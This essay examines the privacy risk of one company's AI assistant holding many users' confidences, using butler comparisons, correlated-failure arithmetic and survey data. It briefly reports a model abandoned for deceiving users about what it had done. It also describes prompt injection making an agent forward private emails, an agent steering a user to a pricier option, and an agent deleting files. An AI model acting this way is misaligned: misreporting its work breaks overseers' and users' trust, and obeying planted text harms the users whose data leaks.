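# The Pennyworth Problem: How a Personal AI Assistant Could Betray Many Users at Once

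## What the problem is, and how an AI assistant differs from a butler

Alfred Pennyworth, the butler in the Batman comics, knows that his employer, Bruce Wayne, is Batman, and he keeps the secret. The Pennyworth problem is named after him and concerns an AI assistant that one company runs for hundreds of millions of people and that stores what each of them has told it. A butler who reveals secrets harms one household, but a single company decision, break-in or court order could expose or exploit all of the assistant's users at once.

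In Batman stories that began in 1964, Alfred nearly dies, loses his memory and becomes a villain, the Outsider. This was serious for Wayne Manor, but it didn't make any other household in Gotham less secure.

Betrayal here means using what a user confided, or the assistant's position of trust, against the user's interests and without permission. It does not require malice by the assistant and can result from a badly configured server.

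The comparison with a butler predates the current products. In *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, a May 2024 post, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes his essay from the year before, which forecast that people would get an assistant that served "as your advocate with others, and as a butler with you". They would want it near them day and night and come to treat it as a friend and a therapist. He warned that it "will act trustworthy, but it will not be trustworthy". Users would not know its instructions or its biases, only that a profit-seeking company had built it at great expense.

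The Pennyworth problem differs from the similarly named Jeeves problem. Miller's *Jeeves Problem* defines the latter as one in which wealthy humans compete with one another through AI servants, and a human-AI pair may do better if the servant manipulates its own master, especially over how much the master consumes. That problem requires only one servant and one master, whereas the Pennyworth problem depends on many masters sharing a servant who works for somebody else.

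### The assistants people use now

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Adding the two figures would be misleading because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Both are centralised assistants, which means that each serves many users from servers and models that one company, the operator, controls.

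Most people use a chatbot by typing a question and reading the answer. In the autumn of 2026, the large companies began to sell something closer to a butler, an agent that keeps working between conversations. Meta was first, releasing Muse on 8 September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, with a built-in web browser that the user can watch. Muse has a free tier and launched only in the United States.

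OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents" with their own cloud computer. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among the tasks. Anthropic's version, Claude Duet, opened on 21 October as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). It was open only to paying subscribers, who had to join a waitlist, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

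These agents still have far fewer users than the chatbots. When Fortune covered the third launch in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026), it was also running a headline in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said over 10 million people had used Muse. That is about one per cent of Gemini's monthly users, and it may include people who tried Muse only once. But the companies want the agents to grow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by Casey Newton of Platformer.

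In Newton's own test of such an agent, his dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about a company vacation policy, and found his lease to fill in an insurance broker's form. To do this, it needed access to his calendar, correspondence and files. An assistant gets such access through connectors, each of which lets it read or act in another account.

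By October 2026 ChatGPT could connect to Gmail, Apple's mail and calendar, health data, bank accounts and, on recent Macs, a user's text messages. On 2 October OpenAI began opening the bank connection to free users in the United States. On 5 November Anthropic started to let paying American users link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. Connecting an inbox also lets the assistant read messages from people who never chose to use it, since other people wrote most of what an inbox contains. Schneier argued in his December 2025 essay *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that a good assistant must have more intimate access than an email provider, a cloud storage company or a phone, and that no existing system came close to the discretion this requires.

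### Where a confided message goes

Suppose a woman writes to the assistant on her phone that she has started drinking again, and asks how to tell her husband.

A user's conversations are stored first in the app, where anyone who can unlock the phone may find them. ChatGPT now partly addresses this with locked chats, which disappear from the ordinary history and open only with a PIN or the device's own authentication. OpenAI notes that locking a chat doesn't change the settings for retention and model improvement. The lock therefore protects the chat from someone who has the phone, such as the user's husband, but doesn't affect what the operator stores.

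The app then encrypts the message and sends it over the internet. Her network provider can see that she is using the assistant, but cannot read what she wrote. The operator's server has to decrypt the message, because an ordinary model can only compute on readable text. This is the first real difference from a private message between two friends, which a well-designed service delivers without being able to read it. Sometimes another company also handles the message. OpenAI lets some users text their dots, and relies on an outside firm, Linq, to send and receive the messages. OpenAI says that it and specialist security firms have tested this arrangement extensively for weaknesses.

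On the server, software assembles a longer document around her question. It contains the operator's standing instructions (which she normally never sees), the conversation so far, stored facts about her, and whatever the connectors have fetched. The model is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It converts that document into a reply one fragment at a time, and answering her does not change the numbers. If the assistant brings up her drinking next month, that is because the operator's software saved some text and gave it to the model again.

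The operator therefore keeps several records, including the chat history, which the user can scroll through, and the logs, which engineers use to find faults and abuse. The logs may include the content of a conversation or only its time and account. Employees with the right permissions can access these records, and so can an intruder who steals an employee's credentials. A court or government agency can seek them from the operator without touching the user's phone.

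Memory is another, more condensed copy. It consists of facts about a user that the assistant stores and brings into later conversations, so three rambling paragraphs about a bad winter might become one line, such as "drinking again, husband unaware." Since July 2026, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries, sorted by category, that users can edit or delete individually. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual users, both free and paying, but health and beliefs stay out unless the user switches them on, so the line about drinking should not appear by default.

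An assistant that remembers facts about a user can use or reveal them in ways the user did not expect. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up medical information to recommend a restaurant. The lookup may be useful, since the user may have an allergy, but the user may never have expected it. The paper also points out that an assistant can reveal private history when it explains a recommendation. In the case of the woman and her husband, if he is reading over her shoulder when the assistant suggests a restaurant "because it has no bar", the explanation reveals her private history to him.

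Finally, if the operator's policy and her settings allow it, the operator may copy the conversation into the data it uses to train later models. Many people never open the settings, so the defaults matter a great deal. Meta, for example, may by default use the queries that Muse users send to its models, though Axios reported that users can turn this off.

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history and tells the operator to delete the stored conversation, on a schedule that varies by company. It may not remove other copies. A memory entry is a separate record and may need its own deletion, and an email that an agent has already sent is in someone else's inbox. If a model has already trained on the text, the text can't be individually deleted from the model, because training spreads each document's influence across billions of numbers. The reliable way to remove that influence is to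 train the model again without the text. A temporary chat avoids creating some of these copies. In ChatGPT, it creates no memories and stays out of the history unless the user saves it, but the messages still go to the same servers.

Even people who build their own assistant struggle to avoid those servers. In *How I built my own personal AI agent*, Lambert (2026) describes spending three weeks building a private alternative to Muse, dots and Duet that keeps notes and files on hardware at home. Voice requests still go to one of Anthropic's models, and Lambert acknowledges that anything sent there is shared with the company. Running a model at home instead would have required a $5,000 server.

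### How the butler compares

A butler serves one household, and a family doctor or lawyer may have hundreds or thousands of clients. Each knows only the secrets of the people they serve. ChatGPT and Gemini each serve around a billion people, so the risk depends on scale as much as on trust, because a single failure could affect many users at once.

A butler also forgets. He remembers a quarrel but not the words, and probably gets the year wrong. The assistant's records have the exact words and the minute the user typed them. Even complete records can give a wrong picture of someone, though. Schneier complains that present assistants work from partial and inaccurate context and cannot distinguish who a person is from who that person used to be. If a woman stopped drinking two years ago, her file may still say that she drinks.

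A butler can reveal what he knows only by telling people, one at a time, and they may not believe him, whereas a database can be copied in minutes and the copy is as good as the original. Fortune (2026) reported that a manufacturer's servers treated a man named Sammy Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He could have watched their live cameras, switched on their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the fault instead. People don't confide in vacuum cleaners as they might in a butler, but he would have had to bribe several thousand human servants to get the same access.

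Alfred takes orders from Wayne, who also pays him. A centralised assistant follows the operator's instructions first and the user's requests within the limits those instructions set, and the operator can change the instructions for everyone in an afternoon. The assistant's funding may also come from somewhere other than the user. Muse carries no advertising, but Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. This gives Meta a reason to want its users to buy things, though it does not show that Muse pushes them to.

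A butler keeps secrets out of affection, conscience and fear of losing his job. Doctors and lawyers also have professional duties and, in many countries, privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence. An AI assistant has no conscience to appeal to and no job to lose, so its discretion depends on general law and on the operator's engineering, published policy and fear of scandal.

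An AI assistant has some advantages over a butler. A butler may drink, hold a grudge or sell a memoir, and software does none of these things. An assistant can also work under limits that no household could impose on a servant. A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the user's accounts and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Axios reported that a user can let Muse read an account without letting it change anything there. Good permissions like these lower the risk from the assistant's own mistakes, but they do much less to protect the user from the company that runs the permission system.

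### Who could betray the user, and how

The operator, a government or a third party could betray a user. A third party is anyone else, such as a hacker, an advertiser, an opponent in a lawsuit or a stranger who sends the assistant a message. Each of them could either get the user's data out of the system or turn the assistant against the user.

Data leaving the system is the easier form to picture. An operator's employee might read chats out of curiosity, a government might order the operator to hand over an account, or a thief might copy the database. Litigants may also get the records, even if they are kept at home. When Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that keeps a searchable record on a person's computer of everything they do there, Schneier relayed a warning to companies that opposing lawyers would demand the recordings and insist that nobody turn the feature off.

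In the other form, the data may never leave, and the user may never notice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a personal agent that deduces its user has a high income and suggests an expensive option, although the user asked for the cheapest. Sellers have long wanted data like this so they can charge different people different prices, and now the buyer's own agent has it. This can happen without anyone at the operator planning it, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

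An assistant can also mislead its user about its own work. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. The episode counts against OpenAI but also in its favor, because it caught the fault and gave dots an earlier model that it considers much better aligned.

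Outsiders can also attack through prompt injection. They plant text in material that the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant wrongly obeys it as an instruction. An assistant with access to a mailbox might then forward private emails to the attacker. The usual defence is to ask the user before doing anything sensitive, but this becomes less effective with use. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex. OpenAI found that more than 70 per cent of those who had connected health data to ChatGPT already let it use the data without asking each time. In September 2026, OpenAI made this the default for new health connections but kept a check for sensitive actions.

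Some failures involve no betrayal. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote on X that she gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac, an account Axios repeated. Only she was affected, but the same fault in an agent that runs on one company's servers could affect every user who had granted the same access.

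## Why one shared assistant is a different risk from many confidants

Butlers betray their employers one at a time, for reasons of their own. If one shared assistant replaced a million butlers, many users could be betrayed at once because they would all depend on the same system. This risk, called correlated failure, exists even if the average number of people betrayed each year does not increase.

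### A million butlers and one service

Suppose a million people each have a butler, and each butler has a 0.1% chance of betraying his employer in any given year. The butlers act independently, so one betrayal doesn't make another more likely. On average, 1,000 people will be betrayed each year. The standard deviation is about 32, so almost every year will have between 900 and 1,100 victims.

Suppose all of these people instead share a single service that has a probability of 0.001 of betraying everyone in a given year, and otherwise betrays no one. Each person's risk and the expected number of victims, 1,000, are unchanged. But about 999 years out of 1,000 will have no victims, and the other year will have a million. The standard deviation is now about 31,600.

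Most failures of a real service would fall somewhere between these cases. A bug might affect only the users who had connected a bank account, for instance. To cover the whole range, let N be the number of people, p each person's probability of betrayal, and r the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 0 if one person's betrayal has no bearing on another's, and 1 if they always share the same fate. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, starts with p(1 − p) for each person. Each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs then adds 2rp(1 − p), because people who tend to suffer together push the total further from its average. The sum is:

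Variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula gives the butlers' result when r is 0 and the single service's result when r is 1. A small correlation has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by the number of other users. Even a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 3,160, a hundred times the butlers' figure.

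The table divides the same million people in four ways. Each service betrays either all of its users or none of them, and r is the average over all pairs of people.

| Arrangement | r | Expected victims a year | Standard deviation | Chance that everyone suffers in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million butlers | 0 | 1,000 | 32 | Effectively zero |
| A hundred independent services | about 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,160 | Effectively zero |
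| Two independent services | about 0.5 | 1,000 | 22,300 | 1 in a million |
| One service | 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 in 1,000 |

The standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. With a hundred independent services, one failure harms 10,000 people, and all hundred will effectively never fail together. A single service has the same average and standard deviation, with r also about 0.01, if it betrays some 990 scattered users in an ordinary year and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of betraying everyone. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the users share, such as a login system or a software update that reaches everyone on the same night.

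Insurers have had to think about this for decades, because their business depends on losses not arriving together. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, modelled 200 risks, each with a 20 per cent chance of costing $1 million. The expected loss is $40 million whatever the correlation. When the risks are independent, the total stays near that figure. When they partly share a common cause, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, very good and very bad years both become more likely. At a correlation of 0.3, an insurer faces a real possibility of losing $100 million. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, stopped covering such risks in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane".

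Security researchers were making the same complaint about personal computers. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by Schneier, the security researcher Dan Geer and five others, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so were vulnerable to the same viruses at the same time.

### When a shared betrayal does more harm

If a million betrayals do a million times the harm of one, the butlers and the single service also have the same expected harm. The service is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of victims, and it is better if harm grows more slowly.

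Political control is a case where harm grows faster than the number of people betrayed. In a parliament of 500, a blackmailer with one member's secrets can ruin a career, but a blackmailer with 251 members' secrets can pass laws. If each member confides in a separate butler, and each butler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal in a given year, the expected number of disloyal butlers is 0.5 and the chance of finding 251 is effectively zero. If all the members use one AI service with the same chance of disloyalty, the chance that the blackmailer gets a majority's secrets is 1 in 1,000.

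A betrayal by a shared assistant could also disable the people who would normally put it right, since judges, police officers and journalists use assistants too. The American president and vice president travel separately for a similar reason. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses that example to introduce the economics of losses that occur together.

Some of the harm doesn't require a betrayal. Pixel Envy's *'A.I.' and Trust*, a blog post, quotes Schneier's argument that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. If fear of the service has this effect, it does so even in the 999 years without a betrayal. But a man who distrusts his own butler also censors himself, so it isn't clear how much of this harm comes from many users sharing one assistant.

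Harm might also grow more slowly than the number of victims. A thief with a million files may not have time to exploit them all. If everyone's private messages came out on the same day, one person's affair might attract less attention than if it came out alone. Rheinberger and Treich quote a related argument about death by the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Schelling thought the family should fly together. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will be left to grieve for the others.

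When researchers ask people about bunched deaths, most don't treat them as worse than scattered ones. In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, people leaned towards accepting the bunched risk. In three they leaned against it, and three were mixed. One of the studies asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent thought so, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse.

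Public reactions to real accidents can look quite different. The philosopher Stefansson notes that Austria held two days of national mourning after the Kaprun train accident killed 155 people, but few would have spoken of a catastrophe in a year when 552 people died on the country's roads.

The answer greatly changes the result of the worked example. Suppose harm is proportional to the number of victims raised to some power. If the power is 2, doubling the victims quadruples the harm, and the single service is about 1,000 times worse than the butlers. If the power is 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road deaths, the service is only about a third as bad as the butlers.

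These surveys are weak evidence about secrets because their questions were hypothetical and concerned deaths, usually fewer than a thousand. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people may be unable to feel the difference between large numbers, which would make their answers a poor guide to policy. The case for faster growth is much stronger for blackmail and political control than for embarrassment.

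### What an attacker pays

The worked example also assumes that the butlers and the service are equally likely to betray. But attackers choose their targets, so the probability depends partly on what there is to steal. Böhme and colleagues distinguish opportunistic attackers, who try the same trick on everybody, from targeted attackers, who study one victim and tailor the attack. A targeted attack takes too much work to be worthwhile against most households, but a store of a billion people's confidences is valuable enough to justify it.

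Some invented prices illustrate the difference. If a butler will talk for $10,000, bribing a million butlers costs $10 billion. Each offer also risks exposure. If one butler in a hundred would report it, the briber has less than a 1 per cent chance of approaching even 500 of them undetected. A $10 million break-in at a service with a million users costs $10 a person, and the thief has to escape notice only once. A government order may cost even less, since an order covering every user takes little more paperwork than an order covering one, although a judge may be much less willing to approve it.

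This advantage exists only for someone who wants many people's secrets. A criminal interested only in Bruce Wayne would do better to bribe Alfred.

A big store could therefore raise the expected number of victims as well as the spread. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a paper on the privacy of language models, argues that central collections of chats create "unprecedented attack surfaces". If the extra attention from attackers doubled the service's annual risk to 0.002, the expected number of victims would double to 2,000. However, defence gets cheaper per person as a service grows. An operator with a billion users can spend $100 million a year on security at a cost of ten cents per user, which is too little for a household to hire a guard. Theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and Böhme and colleagues found that reliable data on such risks are scarce.

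An operator also can't solve the problem by keeping more copies. In *A Rubicon*, Geer argues that duplication protects against random breakdowns but increases the risk from deliberate attackers, because every copy has the same weakness. Three identical databases protect well against a failed disk, but they also give a thief three places to steal from. Geer recommends using different mechanisms that don't fail in the same way.

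### Three ways to lose privacy

A user can lose some privacy as soon as the assistant stores a message, and more when someone reads it, although we have so far treated betrayal as a single event that either happens or doesn't. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combines three theories of privacy to describe such losses.

On the access theory, people have privacy to the extent that others don't have their personal information. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a person or machine merely acquires the information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. A thief who copies a million files and reads 50 of them has weak access to the million and strong access to the 50. Weak access can still do damage, because an algorithm might use a stored fact to turn down a mortgage application without any human seeing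 it.

The control theory is about whether people can decide who receives their information and how others use it. A woman who chooses to tell an assistant that she is drinking again exercises control, but she loses much of it if she can't find out who has the information or get it deleted. She also loses some control if she tells a butler, since she can't delete his memory.

An AI agent can reduce privacy directly, by acquiring information about a person, or indirectly, by making that information available to other people and institutions. It is unclear whether an agent can itself have strong access to information. Some philosophers think that understanding what the information means would be enough, while on another view the agent would need conscious experience. Register and colleagues leave the question open but think AI agents might meet the understanding test relatively soon. The Pennyworth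 problem doesn't depend on the answer, because it mostly concerns indirect losses of privacy, in which the operator, a government or a thief gets the information through the agent.

The distinction also shows an advantage that assistants can have over any human butler or therapist. If an assistant lacks strong access and its operator can keep everyone else away from the data, the user can get advice on a private matter without any person learning about it, which Register and colleagues call "accessless" care.

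Their remaining theory is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. On this account, privacy survives when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Five parameters describe a flow:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the receiver
- the type of information
- the transmission rule, which is the convention for passing it on

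When a doctor tells a stranger about a patient's illness, the patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender and the stranger is the receiver. The information is medical, and the rule is confidentiality. The doctor has broken the rule, so the patient has lost privacy. The doctor could properly share the same information with a nurse on the ward.

### One secret, told to a butler and to an assistant

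The woman who has started drinking again could confide in either a butler or an assistant. The table compares the two conversations.

| Parameter | Butler | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The woman and, indirectly, her husband | The same |
| Sender | The woman | The woman, plus any connected account that supplies more about her |
| Receiver | One man who knows the household | The operator's servers, and any staff or contractors who have access to them |
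| Type of information | A conversation that he partly remembers | Her exact words, the time, and anything the software infers |
| Transmission rule | Discretion, except perhaps in an emergency | The operator's policy, her settings and the law |

Old and familiar norms govern what the butler may disclose. He may call a doctor if he finds his employer unconscious, but he must not mention her drinking to the neighbours. Few such norms exist yet for AI assistants. A user may think of hers as a friend, a therapist or a diary, while the operator's terms define it as a software service. This makes contextual integrity harder to apply, since applying the theory means judging a new flow of information against established expectations.

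Under Nissenbaum's method, an unfamiliar flow of information can be acceptable, depending on whether it serves the purposes of the setting and how it affects the people involved and society more widely. Suppose the assistant compares her messages with her calendar and notices that she drinks after difficult meetings. This is a new type of information that the butler might never have worked out, but it could help her to stop. Now suppose she asks the assistant to fill in a life insurance form, and it sends off her confession as the answer to a question about alcohol. The form may well require an honest answer, but the assistant has moved what she said in one setting into another without first asking, as a sensible butler would, whether she still wanted to apply.

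Sometimes a confidant ought to break a confidence. Register and colleagues discuss therapists, who may have to warn others when a client poses a serious danger. An AI therapist that reports too readily betrays people for no reason, and one that reports too rarely may fail to prevent harm. Human therapists make both mistakes separately, but if an operator sets the reporting threshold badly in shared software, the software makes the same mistake with every client.

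### Careful companies and gossiping friends

A large operator may be less likely to betray its users than a butler is to betray his employer, because it can afford security engineers and strict controls on its staff. Suppose its probability of betraying everyone is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected number of victims falls from 1,000 to 100, but the standard deviation is about 10,000, still more than 300 times the butlers' figure.

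Someone who cares only about their own secrets is better off with this operator, because their personal risk is ten times lower. For society, the operator is worse only if doubling the number of victims multiplies the harm by more than about 2.5. Mass blackmail of politicians could meet that condition, but the leak of a million embarrassing chats probably wouldn't. So if one operator is safer by a large enough margin, the argument can fail for most kinds of harm.

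Real human confidants are also much less discreet than the imaginary butlers. The Arizona State University article *Did you hear what he did?* (ASU News, 2022) reports that people revealed 30 per cent of the secrets they knew about others, and 26 per cent of those that someone close had confided to them directly. At the lower rate, if a million people each told a friend one secret, the friends would pass on about 260,000 of them.

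This is good evidence against romanticising human confidants, but it doesn't show that an assistant is 260 times safer than a friend. The 26 per cent is a share of secrets, not an annual risk, and a confidant who revealed a secret may have told only one other person, which does less damage than a leak that anyone can search.

Whether people reveal a secret also depends on what it is. In one experiment in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022), the source of the figures above, about 140 people were asked to imagine that a friend had begged them to keep a secret. When the secret was something they would consider morally wrong, 34 per cent said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14 per cent when it wasn't. Across nine studies, moral outrage and a wish to punish helped explain why people talked.

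People who get into an assistant's records may act out of outrage, even though the assistant itself has none. Salerno and Slepian based one of their studies on a real case from 2012, in which an anti-abortion activist hacked Britain's largest abortion provider and threatened to release patients' records. Because the provider kept those records together, the activist could threaten a great many strangers, while an outraged friend can expose only the few people who confided in them.

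The shared assistant is also easier to supervise than a million butlers, because a team of auditors could examine the one company that runs it. One repair could then protect every user by the next morning. This helps only if somebody finds the fault. A family may discover that its butler talks when the gossip gets back to them, but a user can't see what happens on the company's servers.

After a global computer outage, Geer argued that systems should never fail silently and that their makers should build and test remedies in advance. But Geer thought cascading failures were inevitable once any technology became universal, and concluded that security policy and competition policy now belong together.

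However, splitting users among more companies may make each company more likely to fail. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* warns that small providers may be less stable and spend less on security. Suppose a hundred small services replace the single one, and each is three times as likely to fail. The expected number of victims rises from 1,000 to 3,000, while the standard deviation falls from 31,600 to about 5,500. No single failure harms more than 10,000 people. Whether this is an improvement again depends on how fast harm grows with the number of victims. If all hundred companies rent the same cloud servers or use the same model, much of the correlation returns, and users get little benefit from taking on the extra risk.

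### What an assistant adds to email and search

Email providers and search engines already hold the secrets of huge numbers of people. A single break-in at one of them could expose years of emails, or searches that people would never discuss with a friend. This correlated risk therefore predates AI assistants, and someone who accepts it for email needs a further reason to object to it here. Three such reasons are that an assistant converses with its users, draws inferences about them and can take actions.

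People tell an assistant more about themselves than they type into a search engine. Schneier (2024), in *AI and Trust*, called existing online services "double agents" because they also work secretly for their corporate owners, and expected AI's conversational manner to make this secret work easier. If a chatbot recommends an airline, the user can't tell whether that airline had the best deal or paid the AI company a kickback. A search engine can bias its results too, but it usually shows a list of alternatives, while an assistant the user has come to trust may give only one recommendation.

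The assistant can also use what a person has said to work out facts the person never stated, which is called attribute inference. *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, an article by the campaigning charity Privacy International, gives an example. Spotify may know that someone is listening to a playlist of depressing songs. An assistant could combine the playlist with recent text messages, and who sent them, to work out how the person feels and why. The charity doesn't claim that such guesses are accurate, and a wrong guess could also hurt the user if an insurer or employer believed it.

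Search companies have long drawn inferences for advertising, so the difference is one of degree. The assistant can combine more kinds of material and keep its conclusions for later. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* describes "compositional leakage", in which the privacy risk appears only across a series of exchanges. A user might find nothing objectionable in any single answer, even though the answers together reveal an illness or a planned divorce.

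The operator has a commercial reason to bring this material together. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) predicts that the winning assistant will be the one that already has the information it needs, such as a dinner guest's allergy, because users don't want to type everything in again.

AI assistants differ most clearly from email and search in their power to act. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants by their ability to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. An agent can write an email, send it and then rearrange the calendar to suit the reply, while an ordinary email service leaves the writing and sending to its user.

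Participants in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of possible AI agents for managing privacy, worried that such an agent could become a "single point of failure", where one wrong action could cascade across many linked accounts. Password managers and single sign-on services already raise a version of this worry, but a password manager stores fixed credentials, while an agent continuously reads, interprets and acts on material from many accounts. The features that participants liked most, such as having the agent act without waiting for them, could also make its mistakes harder to catch.

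A thief who breaks into an email service can read what its users have written and send messages in their names, but must learn who each user's friends are and how the user writes to them to deceive those friends convincingly. An attacker who takes control of a shared agent could have it do that work for every user at once. Relatives of a million users might each receive a different request for money, written in the user's usual style and mentioning a real hospital appointment.

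## How much people tell AI assistants

What an intruder, a government or an operator could do with an assistant's records depends on what users have told it. Surveys suggest a great many people confide in AI, while operators' logs suggest only a small share of messages are personal. Both can be true, because someone who asks for help with their marriage once a week may also send 25 messages about recipes and spreadsheets.

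### What people report in surveys

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. As Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

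Asking for advice doesn't always involve sharing a secret, as when someone asks which phone to buy. The figure for AI companions is more relevant, but it includes some lukewarm relationships. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. Most of the young people with an AI companion also had a person they could confide in. About 93 per cent of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of those with an AI companion must have had one too. Those with a companion reported more loneliness than others, though it isn't clear from the survey whether the loneliness or the companion came first.

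The best recent figures for adults come from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with chatbots. According to a review of the survey by Shimabukuro (2026), the pollster YouGov interviewed 4,268 people in May 2026 to find 1,000 who used AI in this way, and the margin of error was 3.68 percentage points. Half of the 1,000 discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and 53 per cent sought advice about dealing with other people (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*). Roughly one in seven American adults who use the internet therefore discussed personal problems with a chatbot.

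Of the same 1,000 people, 59 per cent would rather talk to friends or family. A European survey found a similar preference among the young. France's privacy regulator and an insurer commissioned it, and the pollster Ipsos BVA questioned 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* gives the share who found it easy to discuss such things with each kind of confidant:

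| Confidant | Found it easy |
|---|---|
| Friends | 68% |
| Parents | 61% |
| Chatbot | 51% |
| Healthcare professionals | 49% |
| Psychologists | 37% |

So the chatbot did better than the professionals, who have a duty of confidentiality, but worse than friends, who have none. In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). This is a low bar, because most people have at least one relative they would not confide in.

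People also confide without being sure who can read what they write. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes earlier studies in which users were unsure how secure their chats were, and others in which users disclosed highly sensitive information anyway. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that half of 18- to 24-year-olds in Britain were comfortable discussing their mental health with an AI companion if it was confidential. Only a quarter trusted AI companions "completely" or "quite a bit", yet two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support.

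All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Respondents may leave out the conversations that would embarrass them most, and two people who report having a "companion" may mean different things by it.

### What OpenAI found in its own logs

An operator can avoid these problems by examining what its users typed. OpenAI did this for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to classify a representative sample of consumer conversations. The system sorted nearly a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent of conversations.

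Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 per cent. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* treats these figures as proof that AI as therapist and companion is a myth.

In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, a billion users would send about 490 million messages a week about relationships and personal reflection, or 70 million a day, even though these make up only 1.9 per cent of messages. The figures don't show how many people send them. It would be 490 million people if each sent one a week, but about 24 million if each sent 20.

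This also removes much of the apparent conflict with the surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* describes a survey of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, 42.8 per cent of whom used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. If the same proportion of ChatGPT's users sent one personal message a week and the others sent none, those messages would make up 1.7 per cent of the total. The close match with the logs is partly luck, because the two samples are different, but the calculation shows that a habit can be very common among users and still account for a very small share of their messages.

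The result also depends heavily on how OpenAI defines its categories. In a broader classification, 11 per cent of use falls under "Expressing", which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. Neither category would necessarily include a request to polish an email to a divorce lawyer, because the system might well count it as writing. Outsiders can't check these choices against the messages, and an operator has reasons to prefer some answers. A company facing questions about emotional dependence, for example, would probably rather report 1.9 per cent than 11.

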